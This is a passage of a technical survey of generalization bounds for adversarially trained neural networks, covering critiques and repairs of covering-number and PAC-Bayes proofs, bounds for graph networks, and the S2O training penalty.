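Zero training loss here means a robust margin of at least $\gamma$ on every training example. The improvement also helps only when $V/n$ is below 1, which the theorem's large constants make hard to achieve. Even if the network's own complexity were zero, the theorem would still include a term of about $5.2\times10^6/(\gamma^2n)$, which is 87 for $\gamma=1$ and 60,000 examples.

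### Unfolding networks and quantum classifiers

Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, covers the weights of networks for compressed sensing, the task of reconstructing a signal from a small number of noisy linear measurements. An unfolding network turns each iteration of a classical reconstruction algorithm into a layer. In Kouni's network, all layers share one learned $N\times d$ matrix with $N>d$, which is meant to map the $d$-dimensional signal to a vector with few large entries. The attacker moves the measurements a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon$, using the normalized gradient step of FGM.

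Kouni bounds how much the attacked output can change when the weight matrix shared by the layers changes. The bound uses a Lipschitz constant that grows exponentially with the number of layers and linearly with $\varepsilon$. But Kouni assumes bounded outputs, so Dudley's integral has a fixed upper limit and the constant appears only inside a logarithm, as in the ramp-loss version of the weight cover. Because the layers share their weights, the cover has to approximate only $Nd$ numbers, whatever the depth.

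With the signal dimension and other constants held fixed, Kouni summarizes the result as a gap of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{NL\ln(1+\varepsilon)}n}.$$

This summary is too optimistic for weak attacks, since it goes to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. The logarithm of a constant like $C^L(1+\varepsilon)$ is $L\ln C+\ln(1+\varepsilon)$, so the sum $L+\ln(1+\varepsilon)$ should replace the product $L\ln(1+\varepsilon)$. The theorem's bound then barely grows with $\varepsilon$ for small attacks. In Kouni's ten-layer experiment on CIFAR-10, the gap in mean squared error rose from 0.000018 at $\varepsilon=0.01$ to 0.000116 at $\varepsilon=1$. This growth fits the summary formula better than the theorem behind it, though Kouni reads it as support for the theory. Test errors also fell as $N$ increased, although the bound on the gap grows like $\sqrt N$.

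The theorem covers only this gradient attack, not the true robust loss, and it assumes that the gradient has length at least $\kappa>0$ for every matrix in the class. This assumption is not enough for the Lipschitz claim, because the slope of the activation function, like the ReLU's, jumps from 0 to 1. Comparing the two networks at an intermediate adversarial example would avoid both difficulties. That argument needs only that the output be Lipschitz in the weights at a fixed input, and it would give a bound for the strongest attack within the radius.

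*On the Generalization of Adversarially Trained Quantum Classifiers* (2025) uses covering numbers and Dudley's integral to bound the adversarial Rademacher complexity of classifiers that run on quantum computers.

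## An attempt to match the standard rate with a uniform cover

A cover of the weights adds a factor that grows with the width, and a grid over the perturbations adds a factor of at least $\sqrt d$. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao and colleagues try to remove both factors with a robust bound in which the width and the dimension appear explicitly only in a logarithm. Their proof has a gap, because they choose each approximating matrix to fit an input that depends on that choice. Choosing the matrix first closes the gap, so the theorem still holds up to constants.

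### The theorem

Let $s_i$ limit the spectral norm of $W_i$, and let $a_i$ limit its entrywise $\ell_1$ norm $\|W_i\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of all its entries. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes by at most $c$ times the Euclidean change in the scores. For the ramp loss, $c=2/\gamma$. Under a Euclidean attack, the theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every network in the class satisfies

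$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)-R_n^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\le\tilde O\left(\frac{c(B+\varepsilon)\prod_is_i}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{a_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\right).$$

The theorem holds for any perturbation set and requires neither a condition on the gradient nor a surrogate loss. For non-Euclidean attacks, the greatest length of an attacked training input replaces $B+\varepsilon$.

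The complexity term in the robust theorem is the same as in the first version of the standard covering bound by Bartlett and colleagues, except that it has $B+\varepsilon$ in place of $B$. It does not match their final version, which replaces $\|W_i\|_1$ with the sum of row lengths $\|W_i\|_{2,1}$. This sum is never larger than $\|W_i\|_1$ and can be much smaller. For example, a single row of 784 equal weights with Euclidean length 1 has an $\ell_1$ norm of 28.

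Xiao and colleagues conclude in their two-page abstract in the conference proceedings that the complexity of standard and robust generalization is "nearly identical". The theorem supports a weaker conclusion, because it compares two upper bounds and either may be far from the true complexity.

### A list of matrices that does not depend on the data

The entrywise norm matters because of how Maurey sparsification builds its list of candidates. Let $E$ be any matrix with a single entry of $1$ or $-1$ and zeros elsewhere. If $\|W\|_1\le a$, then $W$ is $a$ times a weighted average of such matrices. A candidate is $a$ times an unweighted average of $k$ of them. A layer with $h_{j-1}$ inputs and $h_j$ outputs has $2h_jh_{j-1}$ possible matrices $E$, so there are at most $(2h_jh_{j-1})^k$ candidates.

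The first version of the standard proof sparsifies the product $WX$, where the columns of $X$ are the $n$ inputs to the layer. Each building block $EX$ copies one feature, meaning one coordinate across all $n$ inputs, into one row of the output. If no feature has length above $b$, some candidate $W'$ satisfies

$$\|(W-W')X\|_F\le\frac{ab}{\sqrt k}.$$

Which candidate is close depends on $X$, but the list of candidates does not.

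With the row-length norm, the standard proof first divides each feature by its length. The candidate matrices then contain these lengths, so changing the data changes the whole list of candidates. Under attack, the data depend on the network, so each network would have its own list. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by using the entrywise norm.

They call a finite set $\mathcal C$ of matrices a uniform cover at scale $\tau$ if, for every $W$ in the class and every data matrix $X$ up to a given size, some $W'\in\mathcal C$ satisfies $\|(W-W')X\|_F\le\tau$. The same $\mathcal C$ must work for every such $X$, but the choice of $W'$ may depend on $X$.

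### Picking the matrix too late

To cover the robust losses, the proof replaces the matrices of a network $f$ with matrices $W_1',\dots,W_L'$ from the covers, which gives a network $f'$. It compares $f$ and $f'$ at an intermediate adversarial example $\bar x_i$ for each training example, where the ordinary losses differ by at least as much as the robust losses. Let $Z_j$ hold the inputs that layer $j$ receives when the attacked examples are $\bar x_1,\dots,\bar x_n$. The induction over layers needs

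$$\|(W_j-W_j')Z_j\|_F\le\tau_j,$$

and Xiao and colleagues take this inequality from the definition of a uniform cover.

But $\bar x_i$ is the worst input of either $f$ or $f'$, so $Z_j$ can depend on $W_j'$. The definition provides a good $W_j'$ once $Z_j$ is known, and here $Z_j$ is not known until someone has chosen $W_j'$. Written out, the definition says

$$\text{for every }W\text{ and every }X\text{ there is a }W'\in\mathcal C\text{ with }\|(W-W')X\|_F\le\tau,$$

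while a safe induction would use

$$\text{for every }W\text{ there is a }W'\in\mathcal C\text{ such that, for every }X,\ \|(W-W')X\|_F\le\tau.$$

The first statement does not imply the second. A counterexample uses linear scores in two dimensions, one training example with label $+1$, and a perturbation set containing only the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The classifier to approximate is $w=(0,0)$, and the cover has two elements.

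| Weights | Score at $(1,0)$ | Score at $(0,1)$ | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w=(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First cover element, $(-1,0)$ | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Second cover element, $(0,-1)$ | 0 | −1 | −1 |

At each of the two inputs, one cover element agrees with $w$ exactly, but both elements have a worst-case score of $-1$, while $w$ has a worst-case score of 0. Choosing the second element because it is exact at $(1,0)$ makes $(0,1)$ the intermediate adversarial example. Switching to the first element moves that example to $(1,0)$, so neither choice agrees with $w$ at the input where the comparison takes place.

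The error can grow with the dimension, even when the definition holds for all data matrices. In $d$ dimensions, let the class contain the zero vector and the $d$ vectors $-e_1,\dots,-e_d$, where $e_j$ is the unit vector along coordinate $j$, and let the cover contain every vector in the class except zero. For any $n$ inputs of length at most 1, the mean squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to at most 1. Some coordinate $j$ therefore has a root-mean-square value of at most $1/\sqrt d$, so $-e_j$ is within that root-mean-square distance of the zero classifier on these inputs. Now let all training inputs be zero, with label $+1$, and let the attacker move each by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. Every $-e_j$ then has a worst-case score of $-1$ on every example, while the zero classifier's score stays at 0. For $d=3072$, the cover is accurate to 0.018 on any fixed dataset but has an error of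 1 under attack. The definition alone can therefore lose a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is one of the factors the theorem is meant to remove.

*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) draws a related distinction between covers that measure distance only at the sample points and covers in the uniform norm, the largest difference over all inputs. Only the latter control the adversarial risk, because two functions can agree at the sample points and differ elsewhere in the perturbation sets. A uniform cover in the sense of Xiao and colleagues need not be a cover in the uniform norm, because its approximating matrix may change with the input.

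### Choosing the matrix first

A cover of the weights themselves can use Maurey's lemma, although Xiao and colleagues write that it cannot. Bartlett and colleagues state the lemma for any Hilbert space, and matrices with the Frobenius norm form such a space. Neither paper applies the lemma this way, but the argument is short.

Sparsify $W$ instead of $WX$. The building blocks are now the matrices $E$, each of Frobenius norm 1, so some candidate $W'$ satisfies

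$$\|W-W'\|_F\le\frac a{\sqrt k}.$$

For every data matrix $X$ it follows that

$$\|(W-W')X\|_F\le\|W-W'\|_F\,\|X\|_F\le\frac{a\,\|X\|_F}{\sqrt k}.$$

This is the second order of choice, in which $W'$ depends only on $W$, so the attacker may react to it freely. Only the rule for picking from the list of candidates has changed. The size of the data now enters through $\|X\|_F$, which also appears in the final standard bound.

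The list stays small because the $\ell_1$ norm is bounded. For a million weights with $a=1$ and a permitted distance of 0.1, $k=100$ terms are enough, and the logarithm of the list's length is about 1,450, compared with 3.4 million for a Frobenius ball of radius 1. A Frobenius ball contains matrices with a million entries of similar size, and a good approximation has to get most of them right. If the entries' absolute values sum to at most 1, few entries can be large, and an approximation with at most 100 nonzero entries is close enough.

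A sparse average may have a larger spectral norm than the class allows. For example, the $100\times100$ identity divided by 100 has an $\ell_1$ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of 0.01, but each of its one-term averages has a spectral norm of 1. Before combining the layers, we can fix this by replacing each candidate for layer $j$ with a member of the class within distance $\delta_j=a_j/\sqrt{k_j}$ of it, and dropping the candidate if there is no such member. Every $W_j$ in the class is then within $2\delta_j$ of a matrix on the new list that also obeys the class's norm limits.

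The rest is the layer-by-layer replacement from the weight cover, with spectral norms in the product. At every input $x$ of length at most $B+\varepsilon$,

$$\|f(x)-f'(x)\|_2\le2(B+\varepsilon)\Big(\prod_is_i\Big)\sum_{j=1}^L\frac{\delta_j}{s_j}.$$

The intermediate adversarial examples are among these inputs, so $c$ times the right-hand side bounds the difference between the robust losses. Dividing the permitted error $\zeta$ among the layers to make the lists as short as possible gives

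$$\ln N(\zeta)\le\frac{8\,c^2(B+\varepsilon)^2\prod_is_i^2}{\zeta^2}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L\Big(\frac{a_i}{s_i}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^3\ln(2d_{\max}^2),$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest of $d$, $h$ and the number of classes. The 8 combines a factor of 4, from the doubled distances, with a factor of 2 for rounding each $k_j$ up to a whole number. Dudley's integral, started at $1/n$, turns this into the complexity term of the theorem with one factor of $\ln n$ and one of $\sqrt{\ln(2d_{\max}^2)}$.

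*Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (October 2024) uses the same order of choice in a simpler setting, where the adversarial losses vary only with a network's output weights. It reduces covering the losses to covering those weights, and builds the cover of the weights with Maurey's lemma.

### Where the width and dimension remain

The repaired theorem removes the explicit factors, but the ratios $a_i/s_i$ can reintroduce them. The ratio is $h$ for an $h\times h$ identity matrix and $h^{3/2}$ for an $h\times h$ orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same magnitude.

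The small MNIST network used to compare the two earlier covers shows the effect. The table gives the factor multiplying $(B+\varepsilon)\prod_i\|W_i\|_2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, with leading constants set to 1 and logarithms included. In the second and third rows, the nonzero entries of each matrix have equal magnitude.

| Weights in each layer | Repaired $\ell_1$ cover | Weight cover, spectral norms | Perturbation cover |
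|---|---|---|---|
| One nonzero entry | 200 | 443 | 6,300 |
| One nonzero row | 3,000 | 443 | 6,300 |
| All singular values equal | 220,000 | 443 | 520,000 |

The $\ell_1$ cover gives a smaller factor than the perturbation cover in all three cases, but it improves on a plain count of weights only for extremely sparse matrices. If all three layers have the same ratio $a_i/s_i$, that ratio must be below about 2.2 for the $\ell_1$ cover to improve on the weight count. The limit is higher for wider networks. With three square layers of width 10,000 and one nonzero row in each matrix, both covers give a factor of roughly 25,000, and at larger widths the $\ell_1$ cover gives the smaller factor.

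The dimension also enters through the input length $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$ under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. This makes the bound looser than necessary for linear classifiers with limited $\ell_1$ norm, whose exact attack term does not depend on $d$, but it has little effect for dense images.

A cover of the weights is not enough to strengthen the theorem to the row-length norm of the final standard bound. Even a single row of Euclidean length at most 1 can point in any direction, so a list of vectors that is accurate at every input must contain one near every such row. The length of this list grows exponentially with $d$, which puts $\sqrt d$ back into the bound. For linear classifiers under a Euclidean attack, the exact formula shows that this factor is an artifact of the proof. For deep networks, the perturbation cover does use the row-length norm, but its grid also introduces $\sqrt d$.

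The same question is open for networks with bounded Frobenius norms. Xiao and colleagues report in their June 2026 journal paper that their upper and lower bounds still differ in their dependence on depth and width. The paper does not cite *Bridging the Gap*, although Jiancong Xiao and Ruoyu Sun co-wrote both papers. The two results are compatible because the $\ell_1$ theorem does not improve on the journal paper's upper bound for this class. An $h\times h$ matrix with Frobenius norm $M_i$ can have an $\ell_1$ norm of $hM_i$, so the theorem gives a factor of order $L^{3/2}h$, compared with the journal paper's $h\sqrt{L\ln L}$.

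Even without an attacker, the upper and lower bounds do not match. Bartlett and colleagues' lower bound for ReLU networks contains the product of spectral norms but not the sum over layers. Nobody has shown that a bound with spectral norms in the product must include that particular sum, with or without an attack.

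## A PAC-Bayes bound for the robust margin without the gradient assumption

The covering proofs compare two networks at a single input, and the same comparison works for a network and a noisy copy of it. In their 2023 PAC-Bayes paper, Xiao and colleagues use this comparison to prove a robust version of Neyshabur and colleagues' bound. Under a Euclidean attack, the only change to the formula is that $B+\varepsilon$ replaces $B$. The proof covers the strongest attack within the radius and does not need Farnia and colleagues' assumption that the loss is steep.

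### From scores to robust margins

The standard proof requires that noise in the weights barely changes any score. Under attack this can fail for arbitrarily small noise, because the worst input can jump and take the scores with it. Xiao and colleagues therefore track one number for each pair of classes. The pairwise margin of classes $i$ and $j$ is $f(x)_i-f(x)_j$, and the robust pairwise margin is its minimum over the perturbation set:

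$$m_{ij}(f,x)=\min_{x'\in\mathbb B_\varepsilon(x)}\big(f(x')_i-f(x')_j\big).$$

In the earlier example of a classifier on the real line with scores $(0,ax,-x)$, evaluated at $x=0$, changing $a$ from $1+\tau$ to $1-\tau$ moves the worst input for the first class from $\varepsilon$ to $-\varepsilon$, and two of the scores there jump by about $2\varepsilon$. The robust pairwise margins do not jump, because each pair of classes has its own worst input, which stays fixed as $a$ changes. The margin between the first and second classes is $-a\varepsilon$, which changes by only $2\tau\varepsilon$, and the margin between the first and third classes stays at $-\varepsilon$.

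To bound the change in general, start with a fixed input. If the noise $U_i$ on each layer satisfies $\|U_i\|_2\le\|W_i\|_2/L$, the weight perturbation lemma limits how far any score can move. The difference between two scores moves at most twice as far:

$$\big|(f_{w+u}(x)_i-f_{w+u}(x)_j)-(f_w(x)_i-f_w(x)_j)\big|\le2eB\Big(\prod_k\|W_k\|_2\Big)\sum_k\frac{\|U_k\|_2}{\|W_k\|_2}.$$

(The paper states this lemma without the condition on the noise, but the proof uses it.)

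Now let the attacker act. At an intermediate adversarial example $\bar x$, the ordinary pairwise margins of the original and the noisy network differ by at least as much as their robust ones. That point has length at most $B+\varepsilon$, and the fixed-input bound gives

$$|m_{ij}(f_{w+u},x)-m_{ij}(f_w,x)|\le2e(B+\varepsilon)\Big(\prod_k\|W_k\|_2\Big)\sum_k\frac{\|U_k\|_2}{\|W_k\|_2}.$$

In the earlier two-layer network with both weights equal to 1, noise of 0.1 on each weight raised the score at $x=1$ from 1 to 1.21, and the lemma's bound on the change was 0.54. An attack of radius 0.1 lowers these scores to 0.9 and 1.089. The worst-case scores differ by 0.189, and the bound on their difference is 0.60.

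### Why pairs of classes are enough

The robust margin of an example with label $y$ is a minimum over inputs of a minimum over competing classes. The order of the two minima does not matter, so

$$\min_{x'}\Big(f(x')_y-\max_{j\ne y}f(x')_j\Big)=\min_{j\ne y}m_{yj}(f,x).$$

If no robust pairwise margin changes by $\gamma/2$ or more, the robust margin does not either.

If the noise meets this condition, any new example on which $f_w$ makes a robust error has a robust margin below $\gamma/2$ in the noisy network. Likewise, any training example with a robust margin of at most $\gamma/2$ in the noisy network has a robust margin below $\gamma$ in $f_w$. The ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem relates how often the noisy network's robust margin is at most $\gamma/2$ on new examples to how often this happens on training examples, since the event defines a 0-1 loss.

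The noise need only meet the condition with probability $Z\ge1/2$. The proof discards the bad draws and keeps the distribution of the good ones. Splitting the divergence into its good and bad parts gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=Z\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{good}}+(1-Z)\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{bad}}-H(Z),$$

where $H(Z)=-Z\ln Z-(1-Z)\ln(1-Z)$ is at most 1. Divergences are never negative, so $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{good}}\le2(\mathrm{KL}+1)$. Let $R^{\mathrm{rob}}_0(f)$ be the robust error rate on new data and $R^{\mathrm{rob}}_{n,\gamma}(f)$ the fraction of training examples with robust margin at most $\gamma$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

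$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}_0(f_w)\le R^{\mathrm{rob}}_{n,\gamma}(f_w)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{6n}\delta}{n-1}}.$$

### How much noise, and at what cost

As in the standard proof, rescaling the layers gives them all the same spectral norm $\beta$ without changing the network. Each weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. For an $h\times h$ noise matrix,

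$$\Pr\big(\|U_i\|_2>t\big)\le2h\,e^{-t^2/(2hs^2)}.$$

At $t=s\sqrt{2h\ln(4Lh)}$ the right side is $1/(2L)$, so all $L$ matrices stay below this value with probability at least one half.

The bound depends on the input dimension $d$ through the width $h$. Xiao and colleagues define $h$ as the largest number of outputs of any layer, but the proof needs $h\ge d$, because the first weight matrix has $d$ columns and the spectral norm of a Gaussian matrix grows with its longer side. For an MNIST network with 100 units per hidden layer, $h$ therefore has to be 784.

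As in the standard proof, the noise level depends on a guess $\tilde\beta$ instead of on $\beta$ itself. A guess within $\beta/L$ of $\beta$ costs a factor of at most $e$, and the robust pairwise margins change by less than $\gamma/2$ if

$$s=\frac{\gamma}{42\,L(B+\varepsilon)\,\tilde\beta^{L-1}\sqrt{h\ln(4Lh)}}.$$

The 42 is $4\sqrt2\,e^2\approx41.8$, rounded up. (One line of the printed calculation drops a factor of 2, but 42 is large enough without that mistake.)

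With a prior centred at zero, the divergence is $\sum_i\|W_i\|_F^2/(2s^2)$. Inserting $s$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\le6{,}520\,\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\ln(4Lh)\,\Phi(f)}{\gamma^2},\qquad\Phi(f)=\Big(\prod_k\|W_k\|_2\Big)^2\sum_k\Big(\frac{\|W_k\|_F}{\|W_k\|_2}\Big)^2.$$

Xiao and colleagues call $\Phi$ the spectral complexity. Rescaling the layers against each other leaves it unchanged, so the result also holds for the original weights.

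The last step is to choose enough guesses $\tilde\beta$. Yi and colleagues write out this step for the standard bound, and the robust version only replaces $B$ with $B+\varepsilon$. If $\beta^L<\gamma/(2(B+\varepsilon))$, every robust margin is below $\gamma$, so the training term is 1. If $\beta^L>\gamma\sqrt n/(2(B+\varepsilon))$, the complexity term exceeds 1. Between these limits, $L\,n^{1/(2L)}$ guesses are enough, and the chosen noise also meets the size condition of the perturbation lemma. For three layers and 60,000 examples, that is at most 19 guesses, and dividing the failure probability $\delta$ among them adds only $\ln19\approx2.9$ to the divergence.

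### The theorem and its rivals

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every ReLU network then satisfies

$$R^{\mathrm{rob}}_0(f)\le R^{\mathrm{rob}}_{n,\gamma}(f)+O\left(\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi(f)}{\gamma^2}+\ln\frac{Ln}\delta\Big)}\right).$$

Setting $\varepsilon=0$ recovers the standard bound. The paper also divides the last logarithm by $\gamma^2$, which the proof supports only for $\gamma\le1$. The calculation above gives a constant of about 320 in front of the main term.

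The bound is smaller than Farnia and colleagues' bound, which has the extra factor $1+C$. Whether it is smaller than the covering bounds depends on the network, although Xiao and colleagues describe it as strictly smaller than all earlier robust bounds. The table uses the same small MNIST network as before, with two hidden layers of 100 units. It gives the factor multiplying $(B+\varepsilon)\prod_i\|W_i\|_2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, with leading constants set to 1 and logarithms included.

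| Method | One nonzero row per matrix | All singular values equal |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes for the robust margin, $h=784$ | 440 | 3,700 |
| Weight cover, Frobenius norms | 443 | 140,000 |
| Weight cover, spectral norms | 443 | 443 |
| Repaired $\ell_1$ cover | 3,000 | 220,000 |
| Perturbation cover | 6,300 | 520,000 |

The two bounds are nearly equal in the first column, but the weight cover's is smaller once constants are included, since its constant is 96. Its advantage grows with depth if the matrices have low rank. For 50 layers of width 100 with one nonzero row each, and at most 100 inputs, the PAC-Bayes factor is about 11,000 and the weight cover's is about 1,600. When the singular values are all similar, the PAC-Bayes bound is much tighter than the Frobenius version of the weight cover, because its product uses spectral norms.

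### What "no additional assumptions" means

The theorem needs no assumptions beyond those of the standard theorem. Every possible input must have length at most $B$, including inputs outside the training set, because the lemma has to control robust margins on new data. The covering bounds need this only for the training inputs. The activation must commute with positive scaling, as the ReLU does, so that the proof can give all layers the same norm. One must also choose $\gamma$ before seeing the data, or accept a looser bound that holds for a grid of values.

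The training term uses each example's exact robust margin, so a bound computed with PGD might be too small.

For attacks in other norms, Xiao and colleagues let $B$ limit the $\ell_p$ norm of the inputs and replace $B+\varepsilon$ with

$$\max\big(1,\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}\big)\,(B+\varepsilon).$$

For an $\ell_\infty$ attack this is $\sqrt d\,(B+\varepsilon)$. On CIFAR-10 with pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=8/255$, it equals 57.2, compared with 55.4 without an attack. Almost all of this large dimension factor comes from the norm of the images.

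For sparse inputs, an $\ell_\infty$ attack can make the bound much larger. If inputs have Euclidean length at most 1 in a million dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the attack can add $\varepsilon\sqrt d=10$ to their length, so the bound becomes 11 times as large as without an attack. The printed rule is even looser, giving a factor of 1,010 if single coordinates can reach 1. For linear classifiers, Yin and colleagues' lower bound shows that a term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ in the complexity of the worst-case scores is unavoidable. "As tight as the standard bound" is therefore accurate for Euclidean attacks that are small relative to the inputs, and for dense images, but not for every attack.

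Xiao and colleagues conclude that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds are "solely due to mathematical issues". Their theorem shows that a PAC-Bayes bound can omit $\kappa$. For fixed weights and a fixed margin, the CIFAR-10 attack raises the main term by about 3%, so any larger difference between the standard and robust bounds must come from the trained weights and their margins.

### Other attacks and architectures

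The transfer from ordinary to robust margins uses only the length of $\bar x$. If the attacker may choose from any set of inputs, such as rotated copies of an image, $D$, the greatest length of an attacked input, replaces $B+\varepsilon$. Xiao and colleagues define $D$ over the training set, but for the proof to hold, $D$ must also bound the length of new inputs after attack.

They also treat residual networks, in which each layer adds its input to its output: $f^i=W_i\rho(f^{i-1})+f^{i-1}$. Such a layer can stretch a distance by up to $\|W_i\|_2+1$, so the spectral complexity becomes

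$$\Phi_{\mathrm{res}}(f)=\prod_i(\|W_i\|_2+1)^2\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{(\|W_i\|_2+1)^2}.$$

The proof gives no method for making all layers' norms equal. In a plain ReLU network, one can double $W_1$ and halve $W_2$ without changing the output, but in a residual network this also doubles the part of the signal that skips $W_2$. Guessing each layer's norm separately would fix this but make the last logarithm in the bound roughly $L$ times larger.

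Yi and colleagues derive a similar standard bound for residual networks and interpret it as explaining why these networks generalize well, but the formula gives little support for this. For ten layers of spectral norm 1, the skip connections make $\sqrt\Phi$ 512 times larger. The product over the layers stays moderate only if the weights are small. At a spectral norm of 0.1, it is $1.1^{10}\approx2.6$ before squaring.

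Sun and Lin (2024), in *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network*, extend the robust bound to networks that classify graphs. In a graph convolutional network, every node has a feature vector. Each layer mixes the vectors of neighbouring nodes, multiplies them by a weight matrix and applies the ReLU:

$$H_k=\rho(P\,H_{k-1}W_k).$$

Here $H_k$ has one row per node, and $P$ is a normalized version of the graph's adjacency matrix. The last layer averages over the nodes.

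The bound has the same form as for ordinary networks, with $B$ and $\varepsilon$ measured per node. With $N$ nodes, the feature matrix has Frobenius norm at most $\sqrt N(B+\varepsilon)$ after the attack. Each layer multiplies this by at most $\|W_k\|_2$, because $\|P\|_2\le1$, and the final average divides it by $\sqrt N$, so the bound depends on neither the number of nodes nor the number of neighbours. An earlier standard bound, by Liao and colleagues, grows as the maximum number of neighbours to the power $(L-1)/2$, which is a factor of 100 for five layers and ten neighbours.

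The bound lets the attacker change the edges freely, since $\|P\|_2\le1$ for every graph. Sun and Lin infer that edge attacks have little effect on generalization, although such attacks can still raise the training term. Their inference depends on how $P$ is normalized. Their bound for message passing networks, a wider class that allows other choices of $P$, contains the factor $\|P\|_2^{L-2}$. If $P$ is the plain adjacency matrix, an attacker who connects every pair of nodes in a 100-node graph raises $\|P\|_2$ to 99.

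Sun and Lin define the perturbation set as the output of an attack algorithm, which may depend on the weights. The transfer step compares two minima over the same set, so it applies to an attacker who can use every allowed graph, but not to one limited to whatever a single gradient step finds.

### Fitting the noise to the network

The robust theorem adds equal noise to every weight. Yi and colleagues treat the choice of noise as an optimization problem, so far only for the ordinary loss. They look for a sensitivity matrix $A$ such that noise $u$ changes no score by more than $\|Au\|_2$. The noise has covariance $s^2R$, and they choose $R$ to make an upper bound on the divergence as small as possible. The solution is

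$$R=\Big(I+\frac{65\,\|w\|_2^2}{\gamma^2}A^{\mathsf T}A\Big)^{-1},$$

with the constant rounded. If $\|w\|_2=\gamma$ and $A$ has entries 1 and 0 for two weights, the variances are $s^2/66$ and $s^2$. The weight that matters gets much less noise.

The resulting bounds contain $L^2\Phi$ times a factor that depends on the form of $A$. The corresponding factor in the robust theorem and its standard counterpart is $h\ln(Lh)$.

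| Sensitivity matrix | Factor in place of $h\ln(Lh)$ |
|---|---|
| Diagonal | $h^2$ |
| Low rank, for $K$ classes | $K$ |

For convolutional layers, further versions use the norms of the filters instead of those of the full matrices. Yi and colleagues note that the diagonal version is looser for wide networks but has a better dependence on depth. This advantage is theoretical, because $h^2$ is below $h\ln(Lh)$ only if $L>e^h/h$, which is about 2,200 layers even at width 10. The diagonal version's proof uses the weight perturbation lemma at every input, so it would carry over to robust margins with $B+\varepsilon$ in place of $B$.

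The low-rank version would improve the bound much more, making it about 30 times smaller for ten layers of width 1,000 and ten classes. The argument is that, to first order, a network with $K$ outputs responds to only $K$ directions of noise in each layer. But the proof drops the higher-order terms, and the $K$ directions depend on the input, while the PAC-Bayes lemma requires a single noise distribution that works for all inputs.

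An attacker can exploit this even against a linear classifier, whose scores have no higher-order terms. Let $w$ and $x$ both equal the first unit vector in 150,528 dimensions, the size of a $224\times224$ colour image, with label $+1$ and a Euclidean attack of radius 0.1. The worst-case score is $1-0.1\|w\|_2=0.9$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $B+\varepsilon=1.1$ in place of $B$, the low-rank formula allows noise of standard deviation 0.037 in every direction perpendicular to $x$. This noise does not change the score at $x$, but it raises $\|w\|_2$ from 1 to about 14.5, which lowers the worst-case score to about $-0.45$.

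*PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applies the low-rank approach to robust margins and reports a bound in which the number of classes replaces the hidden width. The argument again starts from the matrix of derivatives having rank at most $K$. This rank bound holds at each graph separately, but a robust bound also has to control how the sensitive directions change across the perturbation set.

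### Correlated noise and S2O

Jin and colleagues keep the transfer lemma of Xiao and colleagues and allow the noise on different weights to be correlated. Let $C_i$ be the correlation matrix of all the noise entries in layer $i$, and let $C_i^{\mathrm{col}}=\mathbb E[U_i^{\mathsf T}U_i]/s^2$ and $C_i^{\mathrm{row}}=\mathbb E[U_iU_i^{\mathsf T}]/s^2$. In their bound, the factor $L^2h$ becomes

$$\Big(\sum_i\|C_i^{\mathrm{col}}\|_2^{1/2}+\|C_i^{\mathrm{row}}\|_2^{1/2}\Big)^2,$$

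up to a constant, and the divergence gains the term $-\sum_i\ln\det C_i$.

Correlation can only make this bound larger, although they present it as an improvement. Every diagonal entry of $C_i^{\mathrm{col}}$ and $C_i^{\mathrm{row}}$ equals $h$, so neither norm can be below $h$, and the determinant of a correlation matrix is at most 1. With independent noise, both norms equal $h$ and the determinant equals 1, which gives the 2023 rate. At width 100, a correlation of 0.1 between all weights of a layer makes the two norms 10.9 times as large. The analyst chooses the noise in a PAC-Bayes proof, so the bound with independent noise is available for every network.

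A second version of the theorem assumes that the noise in an adversarially trained network is a weighted sum, $u=qu_1+(1-q)u_2$, of noise $u_1$ associated with clean data and noise $u_2$ associated with attacked data. It also assumes that the correlation matrix of $u$ is the same weighted average of the correlation matrices of $u_1$ and $u_2$. For $0<q<1$, both assumptions can hold only if $u_1$ and $u_2$ are identical. Choosing Gaussian noise with the averaged correlation matrix avoids the conflict, and the rest of the proof still works.

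Jin and colleagues use the theorem to motivate a training penalty called S2O (second-order statistics optimization). They estimate weight correlations with a Laplace approximation, which treats the weights as Gaussian around their trained values, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. For a layer of width 1,000, that matrix would have $10^{12}$ entries, so they approximate it by a product of two much smaller matrices. The penalty applies to one of these, which they compute from the last layer's input activations on both clean and attacked images. It adds about 20% to the training time.

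The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $8/255$. The first four result columns use PGD or the difference between PGD accuracies, except where marked.

| Penalty weight | Training accuracy, PGD | Test accuracy, PGD | Gap | Test accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.33% | 52.77% | 9.56 | 47.1% |
| 0.05 | 61.99% | 53.82% | 8.17 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 61.50% | 55.11% | 6.39 | 48.3% |
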